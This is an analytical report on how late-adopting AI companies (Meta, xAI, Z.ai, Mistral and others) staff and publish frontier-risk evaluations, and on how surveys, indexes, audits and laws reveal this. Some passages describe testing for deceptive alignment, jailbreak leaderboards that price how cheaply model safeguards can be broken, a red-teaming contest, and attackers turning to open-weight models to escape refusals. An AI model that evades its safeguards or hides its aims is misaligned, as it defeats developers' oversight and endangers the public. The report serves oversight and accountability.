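The early 2024 date is only an example, but it shows how quickly a fixed exemption runs out. On BioLP-bench, the test of faulty lab protocols, METR gives reference scores of 38.4% for the average expert and 20% for GPT-4o. A company would have to set its limit well below both. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite, far from the strongest model of its time, scored 24%. A company could choose a later date, but it would then need evidence from somebody's full evaluations to explain why the newer level of capability was still safe.

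### What the thirteen remaining signatories published

Magic, G42, Naver, Nvidia and Cohere wrote five of the thirteen published frameworks. The table shows what they had committed to by December 2025, according to METR's comparison.

| Company | Risks covered | Capability thresholds | Full elicitation | Timing of tests | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
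| G42 | Biological threats, hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Hacking, AI research, autonomous replication, possibly biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse such as biochemical weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Hacking, weapons, manipulation, large-scale unlawful discrimination | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | No | No | No | No | No |

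Magic's policy follows the template's logic most closely. The company promised to develop detailed dangerous-capability evaluations, with expert advice, before it deployed "frontier coding models". Until then, it could rely on simpler tests.

G42 has the most complete written framework of the five. One of its thresholds is a model that helps someone with only introductory knowledge of biology develop a biological weapon, which is about as demanding as the thresholds of much larger companies. SaferAI helped draft the framework, which is different from testing a model.

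Cohere concentrates on harms that a business customer might suffer or cause. An ordinary product-safety team with no biologist could test for most of them. Nvidia does list weapons and hacking among its risks, and it adjusts the risk categories to a model's abilities, intended use and autonomy. Without capability thresholds, much depends on the assessor's judgement.

The table lists promises and has no evidence about staff. All five frameworks include some plan for internal or external oversight, but overseers need test results.

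IBM published only a summary of its existing governance practices. Samsung, whose framework covers on-device AI, has a fairly good claim to the exemption for these products, because a model that fits on a phone must be much smaller than the ones leading developers run in data centres.

The last six had published no framework by December 2025. The British government added two of them, 01.AI and MiniMax, to the list of signatories only three days before the Paris summit opened, which excused their delay at first. But Nvidia joined on the same day and had a framework by March. Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute did not have that excuse, because they had signed in May 2024.

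Any of these companies could have claimed the exemption openly by publishing a few benchmark scores and a promise to do more later. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether a company has checked that it qualifies or has never checked at all. The other two companies without a framework, Z.ai and Mistral, have left more evidence.

### Z.ai

Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey that it had a "Safety Center" with ten or more full-time technical staff. No other respondent gave a headcount, so Z.ai was more open on this point than Anthropic or OpenAI.

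The team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and building classifiers that catch dangerous requests. Z.ai listed no team for longer-term safety research, which the survey also covered. Still, the tests in the template take so little work that ten people are more than enough to run them, so a lack of staff would not have stopped Z.ai from showing that its models were behind the frontier in dangerous skills if it had wanted to.

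Z.ai told the Institute that it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its model before release. The survey form named GLM-4.6, but the Institute applied the answer to the newer GLM-5. OpenAI likewise answered for a newer model than the one on the form. Z.ai also reported that the version it released was the one that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but it published no details of them.

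One answer suggests that the work went a little beyond product safety. Z.ai reported testing what further training on risky tasks could bring out of the model, but only for deceptive alignment and autonomy, meaning whether a model might hide its aims or act independently of its developer. Few product-safety teams would attempt such a test. Z.ai did not tick biology, chemistry or hacking, where an attacker would be most likely to want the model's help.

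It was strange for Z.ai to leave out hacking. GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which its technical report presents as a measure of skill. Meta's Muse Spark scored 43.5%, and Meta ran many other hacking tests before rating it. The two companies may have run CyberGym differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Even so, it is hard to argue that Z.ai was too far behind to need a proper assessment of its model's hacking skills.

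Z.ai's other actions suggest that it believes severe risks are real. It said it could return to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours, had held an emergency drill in the past year and kept a round-the-clock duty roster. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

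However, some of the most important material is still private. Z.ai has a written policy of telling a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk, but it has not published the threshold. It also withheld its internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, because the field is changing quickly and much is uncertain. Other companies face the same uncertainty but publish versioned frameworks and promise to update them.

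The Institute's reviewers gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment but ranked it fifth of nine companies overall, two places above xAI, which had a published framework. The ranking covers many other subjects, including privacy and whistleblower protection, but it suggests that a company with a framework can have weaker safety practices than one without.

### Mistral

Mistral did not answer the survey, and the Institute's entry for Mistral Large 3 is mostly blank. It records no mention of tests for biological or chemical weapons, hacking, AI research, deception or manipulation. The Institute also found no public mention of outside testing before release and no public reward programme for people who report safety flaws. Mistral came last of the nine companies. The reviewers concluded that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and sometimes dismiss them.

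Mistral can reasonably answer part of this. The Institute includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, so Mistral's presence in the index is only weak evidence that Large 3 was a frontier model. A company that trails the leaders will look bad in any comparison of how thoroughly companies test for frontier risks.

Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, under which companies send their safety reports to the EU's AI Office. It may therefore have a framework and test results that only officials have seen. If so, it failed to publish what it promised in Seoul but may still have done the safety work.

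That work would be substantial. The code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations, with elicitation that matches what a likely attacker could do. Outside evaluators should get enough time, computing power and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But these duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", a category that depends on a model's size and capabilities. The public record is consistent with Mistral having tested Large 3 and kept the results private, or having decided that the duties did not apply.

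Mistral voluntarily signed up twice to rules about the most advanced models, which counts against a broad claim to exemption. A company that expected to remain well behind those models would have had little reason to sign. The Institute's findings also don't cover Mistral's newer model, Large 4.

### Open weights

An attacker has to choose from the models that will help, but the safety argument for the exemption compares a company's model with the strongest one in the world. OpenAI and Anthropic protect their best models with refusals, filters and monitoring, and they can close a suspicious account. An attacker can avoid these safeguards by downloading an open-weight model, and gives up fairly little capability by doing so, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. The most useful model for that attacker may therefore come from a company well behind the frontier.

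In Meta's chemical and biological tests, the strongest open-weight model did about as well as Muse Spark, which Meta considered too risky to release without safeguards.

This matters for Z.ai and Mistral because both have released the weights of major models. Z.ai can return to an earlier version within 12 hours, which is useful for its own service but does not affect copies on other people's machines.

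Open weights also weaken the case for testing after release. In METR's template, a company repeats its full evaluation at least every six months, partly because better tools and techniques can make an existing model more capable. The company can restrict a closed model that does badly in the new tests, but once a model's weights are open it is too late to do this. The developer of an open model therefore needs a wider safety margin before release and has to test what capabilities retraining could bring out.

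OpenAI applied this reasoning to its own models. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had trained its open-weight gpt-oss models on biology and hacking to estimate the worst case. It did not do this for GPT-5.5, because it does not release that model's weights. The gpt-oss models got the extra test even though OpenAI had stronger closed models, so a model's rank is a poor guide to how much testing it needs if outsiders can retrain it.

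A developer could reply that its open model adds no danger if an equally capable one is already available. That may be true, but the developer has to test its model to know that it is no more dangerous. And if every company can cite another company's release, nobody takes responsibility for the first open model at each new level of capability.

### Cost, national rules and specialised products

Smaller companies can fairly object to the cost of a full evaluation. The Institute examined a flagship model from each of nine companies, including Google and Meta, and found that none had run a human uplift trial on that model, so it would be odd to demand one from a smaller company like Cohere.

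Companies can share some of these costs. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped fund a randomised trial in which Panoplia Laboratories tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work. The control group had only the internet. A smaller developer could rely on such a trial if its own model did no better than the tested ones on relevant benchmarks. It would need people who could make that comparison honestly, but not a laboratory. Cost is a much weaker reason for not running the benchmarks.

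Z.ai can also point out that it follows Chinese law, which requires testing. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Companies have to show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect individual rights. A recommended national standard from 2025 lists 31 categories of risk.

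This helps to explain why Z.ai's safety staff concentrate on the product. But Zhang and colleagues judge that the rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and cover catastrophic risks much less. A company could comply fully without finding out whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". That is a harsh but fair description of a strategy for severe risks, though less fair to Z.ai's work as a whole, which includes a test for deceptive alignment.

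China's voluntary commitments go further than its binding rules. Z.ai signed commitments that say companies are to name a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams to assess risks. No clause in the Seoul commitments comes as close to requiring a team. The Chinese text also calls for stronger assessment of misuse in "frontier fields", though it doesn't name biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

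Z.ai could also start from an existing framework. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published one for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, and it recommends public benchmarks for biological knowledge.

Z.ai's models have had some outside testing in China. Zhang and colleagues describe a November 2025 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute. The institute tested fifteen code-generating models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and found two to be high risk. One concern was how often people without professional skills could use a model to produce complete attack code. A dangerous-capability evaluation should answer questions like this, but the models were probably already public, in which case the results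 came too late to affect the decision to release them.

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make frameworks compulsory. If regulators did so, developers that defer to national rules would have a much better defence, because following the rules would mean running the tests.

The last argument is that some companies don't need an evaluation team because they make specialised products. This is most convincing for Samsung's phones and least convincing for Magic's coding models. A model that is very good at programming is more likely to be good at hacking and AI research, and Magic lists both among the dangers it worries about.

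Cohere is in between. It sells mainly to businesses, which may make misuse less likely, but a general-purpose language model is equally capable in chemistry whoever the customer is. Cohere could support its claim at little expense by publishing its models' scores on a test such as BioLP-bench beside those of models that other companies have already evaluated in full.

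## What outsiders can learn about staffing and quality

Most late adopters don't publish the number of people who test their models for severe risks, so outsiders have to infer it. The four views differ partly because they start from different evidence. People who credit Meta with a real team look at work that would be hard to do without one, while critics of xAI look at missing names and errors in its model cards. Defenders of Amazon or Microsoft would count security engineers and outside reviewers, whom a search for a dedicated evaluation team would miss. Defenders of a developer well behind the frontier can accept that it has no team and call that sensible.

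### Signs of a team, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence of staffing is a headcount, as long as the company explains whom it counted. Otherwise the number could include engineers who mostly work on making a chatbot more polite, or leave out the security staff who run all the hacking tests. Contractors also make headcounts harder to compare. A company with eight employees and forty contractors may have more capacity now than one with twenty employees, but it could lose most of that capacity when the contracts end.

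When a company names an evaluation team or officer, outsiders know that somebody is responsible for the work and whom to question. They still can't tell how many people are involved, because a team may have three members and an officer may hold the title alongside a bigger job. A company can also rename an existing group without hiring anyone.

Outsiders can get a rough minimum headcount from a report's author list, although some of the people listed may have contributed only a week's work. The list can also be too short. Amazon's reports, for example, leave out the cybersecurity teams. Meta signs its reports with team names, so they don't provide a minimum.

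Custom-built tests are good evidence that a company had access to experts, but weaker evidence that it employs them. Faculty helped develop Meta's 44 attack-related tasks, so a reader who saw only the tasks would probably overestimate how many biologists Meta employs.

A company can buy a set of tests more easily than it can buy all of the elicitation work. Details that help outsiders judge that work include the number of attempts, the tools and whether the evaluators had a helpful-only model. But a company can replace some of the staff time with computing power, because running a test thirty times takes only a little more work than running it three times.

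Job advertisements show which staff a company wants to hire, and its current team may be very different. An advertised post may stay empty for a year, or the company may be replacing someone who left. But advertisements also describe the skills required and the reporting line, so a series of them over several months can be informative.

The text of a framework is the weakest sign of an evaluation team's staffing and quality. A lawyer with METR's templates could draft a respectable framework in a few weeks, and a company can get outside help, as G42 did from SaferAI.

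This order is for estimating staff numbers. For judging the quality of the work, custom tests and elicitation should come first, because even a large team can test for the wrong things.

### A staffing survey with one number

On 20 April 2026 the Future of Life Institute sent a 35-question survey to the nine companies in its safety index. One question asked each company to name its technical safety research teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers, counting each person only once. Five companies returned the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number.

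| Company | Teams or areas of work named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards | No figure |
| Google DeepMind | None listed | No figure |
| Meta | Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment; AI Security | No figure |
| OpenAI | Safety Systems and Alignment, with eight subteams and projects | No figure |
| Z.ai | Safety Center | 10+ |

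Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. The index does not cover Amazon or Microsoft, so there is no comparable evidence about them.

Even complete answers would not have shown how many evaluators a company had. The Institute's definition of technical safety research covers dangerous-capability evaluations as well as fields such as interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. A company could therefore count a hundred interpretability researchers even if it had no one testing whether its models could help people make biological weapons.

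Z.ai's answers also show how unstable such figures can be. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, Z.ai had reported 20 to 30 technical staff across its evaluation, safety and post-training teams, but preferred not to describe what they did. The change to "10+" could mean that Z.ai cut its staff. More likely, it stopped counting the post-training team, whose main job is usually to turn a raw model into a usable product. The number may not even have fallen, since "10+" has no upper limit.

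Two of Z.ai's other answers changed in the same period. In 2025 it described its safety framework as published, with implementation in progress, but in 2026 it said it had not published one. METR and SaferAI had found none, so Z.ai probably made a mistake in 2025 or used "published" loosely. In 2025 Z.ai also reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had tested its model for general safety problems before release. In 2026 it reported no outside testing before release. This second difference may reflect a real change, because the two answers concerned different models.

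### How much silence counts

xAI's failure to answer in 2026 does not show that it has no evaluation team. The pattern was almost the reverse for the July 2025 edition, when the Future of Life Institute (2025) received answers from xAI, OpenAI and Zhipu, but none from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had evaluation staff at the time.

Similarly, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models asked companies to report on their own practices for the 2025 edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Six companies, including xAI, Mistral and Anthropic, did not, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves.

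A simple calculation shows how little a missing headcount proves. Four of the five companies that answered the Institute's 2026 survey gave no figure, although all four have people working on safety. Suppose, then, that a company with a real team withholds its headcount 80% of the time and a company without one always does. If the chance of a team was 50% beforehand, it falls after a silence to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%.

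Five companies are too few to support the 80% figure with any confidence, but the result would be similar at 70% or 90%.

A company's silence about its safety team should carry more weight when it had a good reason to speak. In July 2026 the Institute published its finding that xAI showed no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI still named no such team in the model card it released the next month, though one sentence would have answered the criticism.

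Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. People who know how to get weapons information out of a model could become targets for foreign intelligence services, and rivals may try to hire them. This is a good argument for withholding the names of evaluation staff, but not for withholding how many there are.

### The safety index's grades

The Institute gives its evidence to a panel of independent experts, who grade each company in six areas. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts considered 37 indicators and decided for themselves how to weight them. The Institute averages their grades in each area and then averages the six results. An A is worth 4.0 points and an F is worth 0.

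The July 2025 scores come from the Future of Life Institute's summer edition, the December scores from its winter edition and the July 2026 scores from its latest edition.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Mistral | | | 0.33 |

Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's rise in rank exaggerates its progress, because only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December and Meta gained 0.22. xAI's score changed much more, falling by 0.52.

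Most of that drop had little to do with testing. The panel lowered xAI from D to F for governance and accountability and from C to D for information sharing. In risk assessment, the area closest to evaluation work, xAI fell only from D to D-. The Institute also changed the panel slightly and added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. The new indicators probably explain little of the change, because both belong to an area in which xAI already had an F.

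Meta's grade for risk assessment rose from D to D+ after it published more than 150 pages on Muse Spark. On the Institute's scale, a D means "fragmented assessments" with weak elicitation and no external review. That seems harsh for a company that trained a helpful-only model and brought in Irregular and Apollo Research, though the reviewers objected that Meta had not tested for manipulation. The grade also covers human uplift trials and independent reviews of a company's evaluations. The Institute found neither for any of the nine flagship models, and even the leading companies got only a C+.

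The evidence behind the grades also has some problems. In its summary, the Future of Life Institute praises Meta because its "bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors". A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who report flaws. But the Institute's evidence table describes a programme that covers only privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data, and that has not been updated since Muse Spark's release. The table is more believable because it gives the programme's rules and payments. The error concerns only one of the six risk assessment indicators, but that indicator is important for catastrophic misuse.

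Some of the Institute's evidence on xAI was already out of date when it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Its tables cover Grok 4.1 and the August 2025 framework, but xAI had rewritten the framework in December and published a card for Grok 4.20 in April. The Institute reports no audit function at xAI, for example, but the December framework made risk owners responsible for periodic audits. The complaint about missing tests of AI research still applied.

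In the 2026 survey the Institute also began asking about ties between companies and their outside evaluators. Its table lists Scale AI among Meta's outside testers and notes that Meta did not specify whether there were financial ties. The table does not mention Meta's large stake in Scale AI.

Despite these problems, the index is useful because the Institute publishes the evidence along with the grades. The tables are usually more informative than the grades. They show, for instance, that Meta let outsiders test a helpful-only model and that these tests finished before staff across the company began using Muse Spark. OpenAI's outside tests finished after broad internal use had begun.

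### Scores for documents

In SaferAI's narrower study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the process, with equal weight for each of the four areas. A firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

| Framework | Overall score |
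|---|---|
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

These scores are a poor guide to how much testing a company does. Meta is only five points ahead of xAI, although their published tests differ greatly. Microsoft and Amazon have the same score, although Amazon has published test results and Microsoft's framework contains none. G42 scored higher than Google DeepMind (20%), which has far more experience evaluating frontier models. SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest over G42's framework.

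Some of the scores are also old. Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment before February 2026, so Meta's score is for its original framework. The replacement sets out clearer duties and promises resources, so it would probably score higher on governance than the original, which got 15%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down. They cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card as an example of doing less. They checked whether frameworks contain certain commitments, not how well the resulting process would work, so a company could score well for having a threshold that it had set far too high.

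The governance scores are the most relevant to staffing. One criterion is whether a company has an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% on it, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The median score was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company would score 54% overall and 75% for governance if it copied the best existing provision for every criterion. They fairly present this as proof that better frameworks are feasible. But a company could triple the median score this way without hiring any evaluators, which shows the limits of scoring documents.

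### Outside tests of safeguards

Some outsiders test the finished products instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compares four models' safeguards against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other dangers. It estimates how much an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find a reliable way past those safeguards.

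Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a successful one would probably cost more than $14,000. It found successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, and Grok was the weakest of the four. FAR.AI does not treat a good result as proof of security, since it tried only some of the possible attacks.

Grok was the only model from a late adopter, so the comparison can't show whether late adopters in general have weaker safeguards. Gemini's result is a good reason not to use safeguard tests to estimate staffing, since Google DeepMind publishes much broader capability tests than xAI does, yet its model's safeguards were also cheap to break. The strength of a product's safeguards depends partly on how much a company will spend on filters and how many harmless requests it is willing to refuse by mistake. A small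 team can also copy good defences. According to FAR.AI, other developers already use defences against every weakness it found.

The result does give some evidence about the quality of xAI's work on Grok 4.5. A company that seriously attacks its own product should catch easily found failures before release. xAI either missed them or released the model anyway. Two weeks later it reported very low failure rates for Grok 4.6, but those came from its own tests of a newer model, so they neither confirm nor contradict FAR.AI's finding.

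Public competitions can involve many more attackers. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with AISI in March and April 2025, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave while acting as agents. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Participants who failed could try again, so this rate doesn't measure how safe each model was. The organisers kept the models anonymous during the contest, and outsiders can't use the totals published in May to judge individual companies.

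### Third-party compliance reviews

Someone with access to internal records could answer many of the questions that public evidence leaves open. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies let an independent party check whether they follow their own frameworks. Such a compliance review would not assess whether a framework is good enough to control the risks, which would require an adequacy review.

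The reviewer could turn the framework into a list of specific controls and look for evidence of each one, using organisation charts and policies to learn how the work is supposed to happen and internal reports, staff interviews and technical systems to check whether it does. Homewood and colleagues suggest that an accounting firm could work with an evaluation firm such as METR, which makes sense because accountants know how to audit a company but may not know what a good test of a model looks like.

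Such a review could reveal a lot about staffing. To check whether Meta has kept its promise to give its Director of Alignment and Risk enough resources, a reviewer could ask how many posts are empty, whether the director has requested more staff and what happened to the request. Employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, though others may hold back because they fear the consequences.

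The main weakness of these reviews is that a company can easily comply with a vague framework. Under xAI's framework of June 2026, a reviewer could confirm that the company had assigned its models to risk tiers, but not that it had assigned them correctly, because the framework doesn't define the tiers. Reviews also take up staff time and expose sensitive information. Some of the work is the same whatever the review's scope, so the burden is heavier for a smaller company like Cohere than for Microsoft.

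How much outsiders learn from a review also depends on what the company publishes. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company announces only that a review took place, so outsiders would learn nothing about the result. In the most thorough version, the company commissions a review every year, publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

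By May 2025 only Anthropic and G42, a late adopter, had committed to such reviews. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Anthropic's current policy provides for a review about once a year, covering only whether the company followed its main procedures. The Institute found no internal or external audit function in Meta's framework.

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have outside audits from 2028. Auditors will see unredacted documents, and a company may not tie their fee to the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it. For any late adopter the law covers, these audits should produce better evidence than a voluntary survey.

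### The signs applied to six companies

The evidence of an evaluation team is strongest for Meta, even though the company gives no headcount. Z.ai is the only one of the six companies with a headcount, but it has published almost nothing about what its evaluators found, so outsiders can have strong evidence of staffing but weak evidence of quality. During 2026, the evidence on xAI improved in its custom tests but got worse in its framework.

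Microsoft is the hardest to judge because it hasn't published results under its framework, so outsiders can't tell how much time its security staff spend on severe risks. Outsiders also have too little evidence to tell whether Mistral has a private team or no team.

| Company | Headcount | Named teams and officers | Report authors | Custom-built tests | Elicitation | Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
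| Meta | None | Two teams; Director of Alignment and Risk; Chief AI Officer | Team names and a contact person | 44 attack-related tasks, built with Faculty; some of its own hacking challenges | Helpful-only model; repeated attempts; a rival's model rerun as a check | Replaced in April 2026; detailed duties |
| xAI | None | No team; unnamed risk owners | None | HackerBench; biology and chemistry questions | Little in 2025; unrestricted model for outside hacking tests in 2026 | No numerical limits since June 2026 |
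| Amazon | None | Nova Responsible AI; chief security officer | Ten people across two reports | Chemical picture test; simulations of AI research | Filters left on in some early tests; better evidence for Nova 2.0 Lite | Three capability thresholds |
| Microsoft | None | AI Red Team; Executive Officers | None | No results in the framework | Promised in detail, without results | Two-stage testing; five risks, three with thresholds |
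| Z.ai | 10+ | Safety Center | None for safety tests | None published | Reports further training to test for deceptive alignment and autonomy | None published |
| Mistral | None | None found | None for safety tests | None published | None published | None published |

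## Whether the commitments caused the teams to be built

Amazon, Meta and xAI publish far more testing for severe risks than they did when they signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, but the commitments are not the only possible cause. Over the same period, models became much better at hacking and biology, the EU and California introduced binding rules, and companies had rivals, critics and customers to think about. Any of these could have led a company to hire evaluators.

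| Explanation | When companies should act | Which companies should act |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul promise | By the Paris summit of February 2025 | Signatories, however strong their models |
| Law | Shortly before duties or penalties begin | Large developers doing business in the EU or California |
| More dangerous models | When a model gets better at biology or hacking | Developers of the strongest models, whether or not they signed |
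| Peers and customers | After a rival publishes, critics complain or a big customer asks | Frontier Model Forum members and companies with cautious customers |

These predictions overlap. Companies prepare for laws before they take effect, and the developers with the strongest models are often the ones that the laws cover and that belong to the Forum. The answer may also differ between frameworks and tests, because a company can publish a framework without testing anything.

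### The Paris deadline

The evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect is strongest for the companies' first safety frameworks. About seven companies published one in the first three months of 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February. xAI released an unfinished draft on the day the Paris summit opened, which suggests that it cared more about meeting that date than about the document's contents.

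The other explanations don't fit this timing well. California had not yet passed its law. The EU had passed its AI Act in 2024, but the duties for general-purpose models would not apply for another six months. G42, Naver and Cohere are especially good evidence that the Seoul commitments were the cause, because their models were well behind the frontier and can't have raised much alarm, yet all three had frameworks by March.

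Magic published its policy in July 2024, seven months before it signed the commitments, so its own promise can't have caused the policy. Nvidia signed three days before the summit, had a framework by March, and had probably started writing it before signing. For companies like these, having a framework ready may have been a reason to sign. Others may have planned to publish one eventually and used the summit as a convenient date.

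The deadline is also a much weaker explanation for the testing. Amazon published its first results five months after its framework, xAI published its first model card six months after its draft, and Meta published its reports on Muse Spark fourteen months after its original framework. Other pressures could have influenced the testing during those months.

### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm DWT (2025). Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these companies must publish a framework and follow it. For each new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results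 and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", though a company can report that it involved none.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed amendments that made it very similar to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

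| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Duties on testing | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Assess models against thresholds, follow a published framework, summarise results | Explain the approach to using them and report their role |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same, with a framework "in detail" | Same |
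| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Under the code, lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release | Under the code, required with exceptions |

Neither state requires an in-house evaluation team, but both make it riskier to publish a framework and then ignore it. California prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will let the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. Those sums are trivial for Amazon or Meta, so bad publicity may be the larger deterrent.

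The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover, or $3 billion for a company with a turnover of $100 billion. It can also demand access to a model for testing or order its withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it attractive because regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act.

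The code also comes closer to requiring evaluators than the Seoul commitments or the state laws. METR (2025) wrote a template framework for companies that follow the code, with headings for "Qualified model evaluation teams" and "Adequate model evaluation resources". A company could still hire contractors for much of the evaluation work, but it would need to show that they were qualified and had adequate resources.

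It is uncertain how hard regulators will push. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the EU's AI Office had 38 people in its safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance in July 2026. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting had asked for a safety unit of 100 people.

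A presidential executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome. A Senate draft would replace such laws with a federal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Even if SB 53 survives, California has yet to settle how detailed a framework must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) discusses this and other open choices. A company that expected Congress to override the state laws would have less reason to build a permanent team for them.

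### Testing as the laws took hold

The legal explanation fits xAI best, because xAI revised its framework three times close to legal dates, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. On 31 July 2025, two days before the EU duties began, xAI announced that it would sign the code's safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It published its overdue final framework on 20 August. It rewrote the framework in December, just before SB 53 took effect, and again at the end of June 2026, a month before EU enforcement began.

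Public criticism of the missing Grok 4 model card may have helped produce the August framework, but it doesn't explain why the later versions borrow from California and then from the EU. The law also seems to have had a mixed effect on quality, since the June version describes the process in more detail but drops both numerical limits.

Meta is a somewhat harder case for the legal explanation because it expanded its testing despite declining to sign the EU code. But companies that refuse the code must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way. SB 53 has no opt-out either, and Meta replaced its framework in April 2026, three months after that law took effect. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta among five companies that published fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached in the US and EU.

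Meta's tests, however, followed its models' abilities more closely than they followed legal deadlines. For Muse Spark 1.1, Meta updated its cyber tests because the model had become better at hacking, but it did not update its attack-related chemical and biological tasks. A legal deadline would have given it a reason to update both, so the difference suggests that the evaluators were responding to what they saw in the model. Meta probably had evaluators in the first place because it wanted to compete with OpenAI and Google, which already ran such tests.

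The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such results give a company a practical reason to keep testing, regardless of its Seoul commitments.

Amazon offers the best evidence that the Seoul commitments led to actual tests. It published results for Nova Premier in July 2025, before the EU duties began or California had a law. The model was not especially dangerous, scoring half as high as Grok 4 on practical virology. Amazon presented the work as an evaluation under the framework it had promised in Seoul. The EU may also have had an influence, because drafts of the EU's code were circulating while Amazon was testing, and Amazon later signed it.

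### Companies that didn't sign, and signatories that didn't publish

All twelve frameworks that METR counted in December 2025 came from Seoul signatories. This is weaker evidence that the commitments had an effect than it sounds, because METR was partly checking which signatories had kept their promise, and its list may be less complete for other companies.

The Future of Life Institute's index includes two companies that never signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and neither has published a framework. Of the four signatories in the index that were late adopters, Meta and xAI published one, while Mistral and Z.ai did not. This comparison is far too small to show an effect of signing, because if two of the six companies had published at random, both would have been signatories 40% of the time.

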